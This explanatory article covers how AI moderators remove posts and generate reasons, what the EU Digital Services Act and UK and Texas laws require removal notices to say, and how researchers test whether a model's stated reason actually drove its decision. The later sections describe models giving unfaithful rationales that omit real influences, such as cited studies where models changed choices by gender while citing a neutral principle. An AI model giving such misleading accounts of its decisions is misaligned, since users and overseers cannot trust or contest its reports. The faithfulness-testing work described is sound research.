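# Explanations AI moderators give when removing content, and whether users can contest them

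## How does an AI system remove a post and produce a reason?

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms leave much of this work to AI moderators, which are automated systems that decide whether content breaks a rule or recommend a decision. An LLM moderator is an AI moderator built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. When a platform removes a post, it usually sends the author a notice, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires it to give reasons. Some AI moderators also write a rationale to justify their verdict, which the platform may or may not use in the notice.

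In an invented case, Mara, a user of a large social platform, writes: "A man on the bus called my neighbour a [slur] this morning. Nobody said a word. We should be ashamed." Her post spells the slur out. Within a minute an AI moderator removes it, and Mara receives a notice: "We removed your post because it breaks our rules on hate speech." The platform's rule 4.2 forbids slurs against ethnic groups, but rule 4.5 allows users to quote a slur in order to condemn it.

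### From post to notice

Platforms build their pipelines differently, but many of the parts are common. The check that takes the least computation is matching, in which the platform computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of an image, video or text and compares it with the fingerprints of material it has already banned. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) count hash-matching and keyword filters among the earliest moderation tools and describe them as good at exact matches but easy to evade with small alterations. Mara's post is new, so it matches nothing. If she had attached a racist meme that was already banned, the platform could have removed the post because of that match alone, whatever she wrote above it.

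The post then goes to a classifier, a model that gives it a score between 0 and 1 for hate speech. To build a classifier, staff write guidelines, human annotators label thousands of examples by those guidelines, and training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. The classifier never receives the policy text. It has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains.

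Someone at the platform must then set thresholds. Suppose the platform immediately removes posts that score above 0.95, leaves up those below 0.60 and sends the rest for a closer look. Mara's post scores 0.88, largely because the slur appeared mostly in abusive content in the training data.

An LLM moderator then reviews the post against the written rules and returns a verdict. OpenAI describes the same sequence for some of its products. Small, fast classifiers flag content in a sensitive domain such as self-harm, and a slower internal model called Safety Reasoner reviews it. A human could also step in at this point, and Palla and colleagues describe current LLM moderation as a hybrid in which people oversee the model. No person reviews Mara's post, and the LLM moderator labels it a violation.

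A platform has to tie each violation to a rule, and a post can break several at once, so platforms need an order of precedence to decide which rule to cite. The LLM moderator returns the rule's number, "4.2". The platform's software translates that into a broader public category, "hate speech", and looks up the template for the category. It then adds a link to the post and sends the notice without the rest of the model's output.

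The removal also puts a strike on Mara's account. On platforms that count strikes, a few lead to a temporary restriction, and more can lead to the loss of the account. If this were her fifth strike, a suspension would be based partly on four earlier decisions, each with its own notice.

### Policy-as-prompt

In the LLM step, the platform gives its written rules to a language model as instructions instead of training them into it, as it would with a classifier. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. To protect quotations like Mara's, a platform that uses a trained classifier has to revise its guidelines, relabel examples and train again. With policy-as-prompt, a staff member adds a sentence to the instructions and the change applies to the next post. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this use and released it in October 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and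 run. OpenAI later published safety policies formatted as prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The prompt differs from the public rulebook. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the best length in OpenAI's early testing was 400 to 600, and OpenAI suggests compressing longer policies. The text that the model applies may therefore be much shorter than the rule that the notice cites, and an exception such as rule 4.5 is easily lost when the policy is compressed.

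Palla and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing a prompt's layout, such as switching from paragraphs to bullet points or altering capitals and spacing, affected how well models performed. A classifier learns from so many examples that some accidents of wording average out, which doesn't happen with a prompt. Palla and colleagues also warn that organisations have trouble tracking changes to their prompts. Months later, a platform might not be able to establish which instructions the model was given when it processed Mara's post.

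OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the newer model is too slow and expensive to run on all content. A pipeline will often contain both, but only gpt-oss-safeguard can cite the rules, because it receives them as input.

### Four sources of a reason

Mara's notice came from a fixed template attached to a label. Someone wrote the template long before she wrote her post, and every post given that label gets the same text. Templates are cheap, consistent and easy to translate, but they can't refer to anything in a particular post, so Mara learns the category and has to guess what in her post led to the removal.

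An LLM moderator can instead write a rationale after its verdict. OpenAI's guide recommends that developers have the model "decide, then justify briefly", in a sentence or two or a few bullet points. In the guide's sample output, the violation flag comes first, followed by rule codes, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale. For Mara's post, the rationale might be "Content uses an ethnic slur against an individual." Language models produce text one token at a time, each token depending on those before it, so a rationale written after the flag cannot have caused it. Once the model has written "violation", it is likely to continue with a fluent justification, whether or not the label was right.

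Other systems produce reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before the verdict. The reasoning can affect the verdict because the model uses it as input, but it may have little effect if the model would have reached the same verdict without it. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its chain of thought in a separate channel and then fills in the output fields, so one decision can leave two explanations, the long reasoning and the short rationale. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret.

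The way developers train such models gives more grounds for caution. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, built a guard model (a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe) that reasons before it answers. To get it started, they showed another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct labels and asked it to write explanations to go with them. They then fine-tuned GSPR on 1,383 filtered examples. GSPR thus picked up its manner of reasoning from texts written with the answer already in view. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for each output of

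R = F × (aS + bC), where a + b = 1.

F scores the format, S is 1 if the safe-or-unsafe label matches the annotators' label and 0 otherwise, and C does the same for the risk category. No term scores the content of the reasoning, so an explanation unconnected to the label could earn a full score if the label, category and format were correct. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner similarly, by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments, and says that this taught the model to reason from the policy to the judgment. It may well have, but rewarding correct judgments doesn't establish that the model reasons this way.

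OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when the developer requires a rationale. If so, asking for one can change the verdict. Suppose the platform removed Mara's post with a quick yes-or-no call and requested a rationale only after she complained. The rationale would then explain a second run of the model, which had different instructions from the run that removed her post.

A reason can also be a rule number. If Mara is given "4.2", she can look up the rule and argue with it, and she may notice 4.5 a few lines further down. But she still doesn't know which words in her post were at fault. Citing the right rule is also difficult when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a chatbot conversation violated. At the level where exceptions could waive a rule, the best model returned exactly the right list in 35.3% of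 cases.

### What existing systems return

The model a platform chooses partly determines which of these reasons it can use. Five widely discussed systems differ considerably in their output.

| System | Developer | Output | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | An overall flag, plus a yes/no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | The probability that content violates a policy given in the prompt | Disputed |
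| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Three yes/no answers: harmful request, harmful response, refusal | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Safe or unsafe, with a code for the hazard category | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Whatever the developer specifies: a bare 0 or 1, a rule code, or a code with a rationale | On request |

The descriptions of ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 follow *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* also analyses free-text rationales that it attributes to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation lists flags, categories, scores and input types, with no field for written reasons. The documentation is a safer guide than the paper to what a platform would receive from the endpoint.

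Li and colleagues say ShieldGemma gives explanations, while Chance and Chang report none. The two teams may have had different uses in mind. The model calculates the probability from the weights it gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and anyone who stops reading the output there sees no explanation.

OpenAI's endpoint would give Mara's platform a hate score without indicating what had raised it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not automatic blocking decisions, so the removal would depend on a threshold the platform had set. The company also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. The same post could therefore pass one month and fail the next without any change to the rules.

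If Llama Guard 3 flagged the post, it would probably return its code for hate, which covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race or ethnicity. Mara's post does neither, and she couldn't tell from the code how the model had made its mistake. She would learn even less from WildGuard, because its flags don't identify a category. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots.

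### Three meanings of "actual basis"

A user who asks for the actual basis of a removal could be asking what caused the model's output. Suppose the cause in Mara's case was the mere presence of the slur. Replacing it with "an ugly name" would then change the verdict, but adding three more sentences of condemnation would not. Causes can also include things users wouldn't think of, such as the layout of the prompt.

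The question could also be about procedure, meaning which step of the pipeline decided. If Mara's post had a classifier score of 0.96 instead of 0.88, it would have been removed before the LLM moderator ran, and any rationale an LLM wrote afterwards would describe a decision it had no part in. Thresholds are also part of the procedure. If the platform lowered its removal threshold to 0.85 during a week of riots, the post would be removed because of that change, whereas a week earlier the same score would have sent it on for closer review.

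Or the user may want to know which rule justifies the removal. No rule justifies removing Mara's post, because rule 4.5 protects it. A reviewer can work this out from the post and the rulebook alone.

Platforms can truthfully explain one of these and leave out the others. "Our automated systems removed your post" describes the procedure, and "hate speech" identifies the rule. Mara can't learn from either that her post was removed because of a single quoted word, which is the fact she most needs to argue her case.

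### Faithful, plausible and correct

A rationale is faithful if it names what actually caused the model's decision. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful, so plausibility can vary between readers. It is correct if the rule it cites applies to the post on the grounds it gives. The same terms apply to the reason given in a notice.

If the slur's mere presence caused the removal, a notice reading "We removed your post because it contains a banned word" would be faithful. But it wouldn't convince Mara, who was quoting, and it would be incorrect, since the rules allow the quotation.

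The system could also give this reason: "Your post repeats a slur without making clear that you disapprove of it." It is plausible, and a reviewer with only ten seconds might well agree. But disapproval played no part in the model's decision, and "We should be ashamed" expresses it clearly enough. Of these reasons, this one is the most troublesome for an appeal because it leads Mara to defend her tone, which had nothing to do with the removal.

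A reason can be correct without being faithful or persuasive. Suppose the rulebook also had a rule 4.6 requiring users to mask quoted slurs with asterisks. Mara spelled hers out, so a notice reading only "Rule 4.6" would be correct, and the removal would be justified. But if the model flags masked slurs just as readily, the notice would be unfaithful because it cites a rule the model didn't use. It also wouldn't persuade anyone who hasn't memorized the rulebook.

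### Which platforms use LLM moderators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published reports on its move to LLM moderators. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta reported an early use in which LLMs took posts out of review queues, leaving them up, when the company was sure they broke no rule. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it was testing more advanced models and would move to them over the next few years. It also said that LLMs had outperformed its existing automation and human review in one test on celebrity impersonation.

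Meta publicly announced the new systems in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised to deploy them once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and to rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta calls the goal "AI-first enforcement" and says that people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and that users can still appeal removals. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published the same day, Meta said deployment was beginning.

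These March texts refer to "advanced AI systems", which Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified as tools built on LLMs. Meta's later *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) confirms that LLMs now take part in enforcement. It credits "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps" with a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

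Evidence of how far the change has gone comes mainly from the press. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, with a target of nine in ten for certain content types by the end of 2026. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems often miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that the systems made fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests. Mara's post is the kind of case the employees described, though their account is testimony rather than a measurement.

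We can't infer from Meta's statements how TikTok, YouTube or X moderate posts, because they run their own systems. Discord took part in early testing of gpt-oss-safeguard, and staff at Spotify and at ByteDance, which created TikTok, have published research on giving policies to models as prompts, but this doesn't show that these companies use LLMs to remove users' posts. OpenAI does use Safety Reasoner in production, to block unsafe images and videos as OpenAI's products generate them.

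None of these Meta statements describes sending users a rationale written by the model that removed their post. The closest is an AI support assistant that Meta began rolling out widely in March 2026, partly to help users find out why a post was removed. Meta doesn't explain where the assistant gets its answer. It could repeat the template, retrieve a stored rationale, or write a new explanation from the label. In the last case, one model would be explaining another's decision with little more information than Mara has. Meta separately reports more specific notices for content removed after formal government reports, but doesn't connect that change with LLMs.

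Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, listed better explanations among the potential benefits of the March plans. By October, the Board had confidential access to the deployment of Meta's LLM-based enforcement system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asked the public how companies should make such enforcement, and the appeals against it, more transparent to users.

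## What does the law require a removal notice to say?

In the European Union, a platform that removes a post must give its author a statement of reasons. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out the statement's minimum contents, and Articles 20 and 21 give the author ways to contest the removal. These duties apply whether an AI moderator or an employee made the decision, because Article 17 covers restrictions "regardless of why or how" the platform imposed them.

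The platform must provide the statement by the date the restriction takes effect, and it can automate this step as well. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a commentary on these articles, finds nothing in Article 17 that prohibits automated statements and expects the largest platforms to be the most likely to use them. A fixed template or text written by an LLM is therefore lawful, as long as the user gets the required information.

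### What Article 17 lists

Article 17 applies when a provider acts because it considers content illegal or incompatible with its terms. Besides removal, it covers demoting a post, cutting off payments, and suspending a service or an account. The strike on Mara's account isn't on that list. If it were her fifth strike and led to a suspension, the platform would have to give her a second statement of reasons, this one for the suspension.

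The statement must identify the restriction and, where relevant, the territory it covers and how long it lasts. This matters most when users can't see the restriction. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, limited the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X first sent a general reply that its automated systems might have triggered temporary restrictions. It did not explain until January 2024 that it had wrongly associated one of Mekić's posts with child sexual exploitation. Mekić sued without a lawyer, and the Court of Amsterdam (2024) awarded him damages. In *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) knew of no earlier ruling on the duty to state reasons under Article 17 and no earlier award of damages under the DSA.

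The platform must also give the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". In Mara's case, the main fact would be the word that the platform objected to. Where relevant, the platform must also state whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative. It should name the person who reported the post only where this is strictly necessary. Husovec gives the example of a trademark claim, which users can't answer unless they know who claims the right. Mara, by contrast, could defend her quotation without knowing who had reported it. It is a separate legal question whether "relied on" obliges the platform to name what actually caused an AI moderator's decision, and data protection law may also affect the answer.

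If a platform used automated means to detect the content or to decide what to do about it, the statement must say so. A classifier detected Mara's post and an LLM moderator decided to remove it, so her notice should mention both. If an employee had made the decision after the classifier flagged the post, only the detection would count as automated. But the platform doesn't have to describe its pipeline. The list in Article 17 doesn't include the classifier's score, the removal threshold, or the model's name or rationale, and it doesn't expressly require a platform to reveal that the automated system was an LLM.

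The notice must also state the ground for the decision and explain why it applies to the post. The ground is legal if the platform considers the post illegal, or contractual if the post breaks the platform's own terms, as in Mara's case. A notice that said only "4.2" would identify the rule without explaining how the post broke it. One that said only "hate speech" would be even less informative if the rulebook had several rules under that heading, because the user couldn't tell which one applied.

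Lastly, the statement must tell the user how to contest the decision, including through an internal complaint, a dispute settlement body or a court where these are available.

Article 17(4) requires all this information to be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". In particular, it must reasonably allow the user to use the routes of redress effectively. A notice that leaves Mara guessing what to argue is therefore hard to defend, even if it mentions every item. How much detail is "reasonably possible" is open to argument. A platform that removes millions of posts could argue that it can manage only one template per rule. That argument is less convincing if the platform already runs an LLM moderator, which can write a sentence about each post at little extra cost, although the sentence may not be faithful.

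### Two notices for Mara's post

The notice Mara received consisted of a link to her post and one sentence:

> We removed your post because it breaks our rules on hate speech.

It would probably fail Article 17. The following notice would probably meet it:

> On 3 December 2026 we removed your post beginning "A man on the bus" in all countries, with no end date. Your post contains the word "[slur]", which we treat as a slur against an ethnic group. Rule 4.2 forbids these slurs, so we consider your post to break that rule. Rule 4.5 makes an exception for users who quote a slur to condemn it. We acted on our own initiative, not because of a report. An automated system detected your post, and another decided to remove it. No person reviewed it first. You can complain to us free of charge within six months [link]. You can also take the dispute to a certified dispute settlement body [link to the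 list], whether or not you complain to us first, or go to court.

| Required item | Short notice | Longer notice |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal only | Removal, territory and duration |
| Facts relied on | None | The word at issue, and the absence of a report |
| Automated means | None | Automated detection and automated decision |
| Ground and explanation | A broad category | Rule 4.2 and how the post conflicts with it |
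| Redress | None | Complaint, dispute settlement and court |

The short notice is an easy case because it doesn't mention automation or redress. If the platform added a stock sentence about automated systems and another with a link for complaints, the notice would look much more complete, but it would still lack any fact about the post and any explanation of how the post broke a rule. The label "hate speech" might be enough explanation for a post consisting of a single insult, since the user can reread it. But Mara's post has three sentences and condemns the abuse it describes, so she could reasonably fail to see which part broke the rule.

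Article 17 doesn't expressly require a notice to mention rule 4.5. The longer notice mentions it because of Article 17(4), since doing so directs Mara to the argument most likely to succeed. The longer notice can comply with Article 17 even though the removal was a mistake.

### Exceptions and exempt providers

A provider doesn't have to give a statement of reasons if it lacks the user's electronic contact details, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which broadly means spam. Husovec considers the spam exception narrow. It usually wouldn't cover mass-produced war propaganda, for example, because propaganda isn't commercial. Article 17 also doesn't apply when an authority orders the restriction under Article 9, which has its own rules on informing the user.

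In Husovec's reading, a platform doesn't have to send individual statements when it changes its ranking system without targeting specific posts, or when it attaches a warning label but leaves the post fully visible.

Every hosting service, meaning one that stores content for its users, must give users a statement of reasons, whatever its size. The rules on contesting decisions, in Articles 20 and 21, apply only to online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, and they exempt micro and small enterprises. Under the EU's definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform that outgrows the category keeps the exemption for another 12 months. The exemption doesn't apply to the largest platforms, which the Commission designates by their number of users.

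If Mara had posted on a small local forum, the DSA would still require the forum to give her reasons, but not to hear her complaint. Internet access providers and caching services, which transmit content or store it temporarily, don't have to do either.

### The internal complaint

Mara has at least six months from the day the platform informs her of the removal to file an internal complaint, electronically and free of charge. She doesn't need legal language. In recital 58, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, the European Parliament and Council reject formal requirements such as citing specific legal provisions. It would be enough for her to write, "I was quoting him to condemn what he said."

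If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke no law or rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Husovec infers that platforms have to keep removed posts until the complaint period ends, since they couldn't otherwise restore them. Because the duty to reverse depends on the grounds in the complaint, a vague notice can weaken the remedy. With the short notice, Mara might use her complaint to insist that she isn't racist, whereas the longer one would point her to rule 4.5.

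If a user complains about a removal, the platform must answer with a reasoned decision and tell the user about other ways to seek redress. The DSA doesn't list what this second set of reasons must contain, but Husovec thinks the list in Article 17 probably applies by analogy.

An AI moderator may remove a post without any human involvement, but under Article 20(6) platforms must decide complaints under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated systems alone. Lawyers disagree about how much human work this requires. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that people must supervise the complaint system but don't have to examine every complaint. They rely on the word "supervision" and on recital 58, which links human review to complaint-handling "systems".

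Griffin and Stallman also have practical reasons. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and appeals against even a small share of those removals could overwhelm its reviewers. Overworked reviewers tend to defer to the software they are supposed to check. Griffin and Stallman would rather have well-trained experts study representative samples of decisions. They would also let most people who lose their accounts appeal directly to a human.

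The practical argument is stronger than the textual one. Article 20(6) forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. If a model rejected Mara's complaint and no person saw it, an expert's review of a sample of other complaints wouldn't change how the platform had decided hers. Husovec also ties human oversight to the reasoned decisions themselves and expects at least a proper response to the user's objections.

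The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. On 30 November 2026, it made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta has four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users previously needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, and Meta has promised to cut this to two.

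### Dispute settlement and court

Under Article 21, Mara can take the dispute to any dispute settlement body certified to handle it, and she doesn't have to complain to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. The procedure must be free or carry only a nominal fee for her. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds that she manifestly acted in bad faith.

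The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. The platform must engage in good faith, though it may refuse if a dispute over the same post and grounds has already been resolved. The platform doesn't have to follow the decision, because the body can't impose a binding settlement.

Mara may also go to court at any stage, but the DSA leaves the details to national law and, as Husovec points out, doesn't itself create a right for individuals to sue. According to Peers's summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), updated in October, case law hasn't yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against platforms in court. Mekić's success is encouraging for users, but one Dutch court's ruling on a small claim doesn't settle the question for the whole EU.

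### The United Kingdom and Texas

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 deals more with complaints than with explanations. Since March 2025, services that host users' content have had to run an accessible complaints procedure, open to authors whose posts the service takes down as illegal. For removals under a service's own terms, such as Mara's, the Act places complaint duties on the largest services, known as Category 1. Those duties follow a separate timetable, tied to a register that the regulator, Ofcom, draws up. The Act has no general equivalent of Article 17, but with some exceptions it requires Category 1 services to give recognised news publishers reasons before acting against their content.

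Texas House Bill 20, passed in 2021, is closer to the DSA. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Removal of Content; Exceptions* requires a large social media platform that removes a post for breaking its policy to notify the user at the same time, explain the reason and allow an appeal. The code's *Appeal Procedures* (2021) gives the platform 14 days, not counting weekends, to review the post and report the outcome. The DSA sets no such deadline for internal complaints. But unlike Article 17, the Texas law doesn't list what the explanation must contain, and it doesn't require human supervision of appeals. The platform has to explain its decision on an appeal only if it reverses the removal, so Mara could lose her appeal without learning why.

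The Texas duties are still in dispute. In 2024 the US Supreme Court sent a challenge to House Bill 20 back to the lower courts. In August 2025 two technology trade associations, NetChoice and CCIA, asked a federal court to declare parts of the law invalid, including the sections on notice and appeals (*Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

### Proposals to change the DSA

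As of early December 2026, the EU doesn't appear to have amended Articles 17, 20 or 21, and its main digital reform proposals focus on other subjects. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, after consulting on data rules, cookies, cybersecurity reporting, the AI Act and electronic identification, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It was still under negotiation in mid-June (Renaissance Numérique, 2026).

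The Digital Omnibus could make Article 17 more important for business users. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* reports that the proposal would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation on the ground that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act have superseded it. That regulation separately requires platforms to give business users a statement of reasons when restricting their services.

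The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would mainly reform consumer law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes new rules on deceptive design, influencer marketing and in-game currencies.

The European Commission has begun reviewing the DSA. On 4 December 2026 it invited evidence on how well the law works, including its provisions on internal complaints and dispute settlement. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

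## How can anyone test whether a stated reason drove a decision?

A notice can include everything on Article 17's list and still give a reason that played no part in the removal. Careful reading won't expose this. Reasoning models' writing is so structured and coherent that readers find it harder to notice what the models have made up, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that nobody has a true explanation to compare with the model's own, and that the size and secrecy of commercial models make it nearly impossible to trace a decision through their internals.

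To test a stated reason, researchers usually change the model's input or its written reasoning, run the model again, and compare the result with what the stated reason implies. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a chain of thought can omit an influence that steered the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) corrupted the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. Researchers have since run such tests on moderation tasks, but the results below concern language models in general.

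### Masking the quoted words

Suppose the LLM moderator justifies its verdict on Mara's post with "Content uses an ethnic slur against an individual" and quotes the slur as evidence. A tester records the probability that the model assigns to "violation" for the full post, say 0.91. The tester then replaces only the slur with a blank and runs the model again, and the probability falls to 0.26.

That drop of 0.65 could have two causes. The slur may have mattered, or the model may react to any gap in a text. To separate them, the tester puts the slur back and blanks out a neutral word of the same length, here "morning". The probability is now 0.88, a drop of only 0.03. The effect of the quoted word is the difference between the two drops:

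E = [p(full) − p(quote masked)] − [p(full) − p(control masked)] = 0.65 − 0.03 = 0.62

Suppose the rationale had instead quoted "Nobody said a word" as proof that Mara finds the insult acceptable. The tester masks those four words and, as a control, four neutral ones.

| Version of the post (invented numbers) | Probability of "violation" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.91 | – |
| Slur masked | 0.26 | 0.65 |
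| "morning" masked | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| "Nobody said a word" masked | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| "man on the bus" masked | 0.86 | 0.05 |

E is −0.01 for the second rationale. The words it quotes mattered no more than the words about the bus, so the rationale is probably unfaithful. "We should be ashamed" also has four words, but it would be a poor control because masking it would delete Mara's condemnation, which the model should consider.

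Even if masking a word has a large effect on the decision, that shows only that the word mattered. The model might object to the slur wherever it appears, or only when someone aims it at a person, and masking gives the same result in both cases. A small effect can mislead too. If Mara had written the slur twice, masking one copy might change nothing because the other would still break the rule. The model might also guess the missing word from "called my neighbour a". And if the rationale is only "Rule 4.2", the tester has no words to mask.

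Some researchers ask the model to choose which words to mask, then check whether masking them changes its decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A good score for one model on film reviews would therefore be weak evidence that another model explains its hate speech decisions faithfully.

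*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. To account for this, the tester could run each version of Mara's post many times and compare how often the model returns "violation".

### Changing a feature of the post

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one feature of the input and checks whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. If the stated reason for removing a post is that it contains a slur "against an individual", the tester could keep the slur but remove the target: "Someone painted [slur] on the bus this morning. Nobody said a word. We should be ashamed." If the model still returns "violation", the presence of an individual target probably wasn't needed for the verdict.

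The tester can also change something that the rationale leaves out. If the model allowed the post after the tester replaced the slur with one for a different ethnic group, the group must have affected the verdict, and a rationale that didn't mention it would be incomplete at best.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an omission like this by GPT-5.2. The model had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

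Such clear cases are hard to construct. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that insert random words, because the resulting texts may be unlike anything the model normally receives. They also object to changing only one concept at a time, since a decision can depend on a combination. Rule 4.5, for example, protects Mara because she both quotes the slur and condemns it. A model that applied the rule correctly would change its verdict if either element were removed, but removing only one wouldn't show that the verdict depends on both.

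### Supplying what the rationale calls missing

One possible reason for removing Mara's post was that she repeated a slur "without making clear that you disapprove of it". Masking can't test this reason because it refers to something missing from the post. Instead, the tester can add a statement of disapproval, such as "I condemn what he said." As a control, the tester replaces that statement with an equally long sentence about the weather. If neither sentence changes the verdict, the supposed lack of disapproval probably didn't decide the case.

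Rastogi (2026) ran this test on six open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Each model answered a question by choosing among several candidates with short profiles, then said which candidate it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said it had rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead didn't change its choice.

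The pooled results were less clear. For each of the two sentences, the table shows the number of cases in which only that sentence changed the model's choice to the edited candidate. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, and the p-value is adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

| Models and options | Only the named fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
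|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.000 |
| First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |

Only the first result is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The other two point the same way but are too uncertain to count as replications. In the first, the difference between 25 and 7 is less than 5% of the roughly 380 cases. The named fact also tended to read more fluently in context than the control, and the effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in fluency.

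Rastogi's strongest finding came from adding an irrelevant sentence, so it had nothing to do with the content of the reason. With six options, adding the sentence to a candidate switched the model's choice to that candidate more often when the model had rejected it than when the model hadn't mentioned it (36 cases against 9). The rejected candidate may have been the runner-up, which a small change could push into first place. A post near the boundary between "allowed" and "violation" could be just as sensitive, so a test in Mara's case also needs the irrelevant sentence as a control.

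About 32% of the model's specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A user can spot this kind of error without running a test, and Mara only needs to point to the words "We should be ashamed."

Small technical choices affected the conclusions too. The first version of Rastogi's software misread which candidate the model had chosen in 17.1% of the responses he could check, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. He also measured the probability of each option directly. This measure sometimes disagreed with the written choice, and it failed completely for the one reasoning model, which always began with its reasoning instead of an answer.

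### Planting a cue

Testers can also add a cue that shouldn't affect the decision. For Mara's post, they could add this line to the prompt: "A senior reviewer has already marked this post as hate speech." Suppose the model allows the post without that line and removes it with the line, but the rationale mentions only the slur. Since nothing else in the input changed, the testers know that the rationale omitted something that changed the verdict.

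The test works only if the planted cue changes the verdict. Mayne and colleagues argue that such cues sway newer models less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to examine. They call this the vanishing signal problem. A model that isn't swayed by the cue may still give unfaithful reasons for its other decisions.

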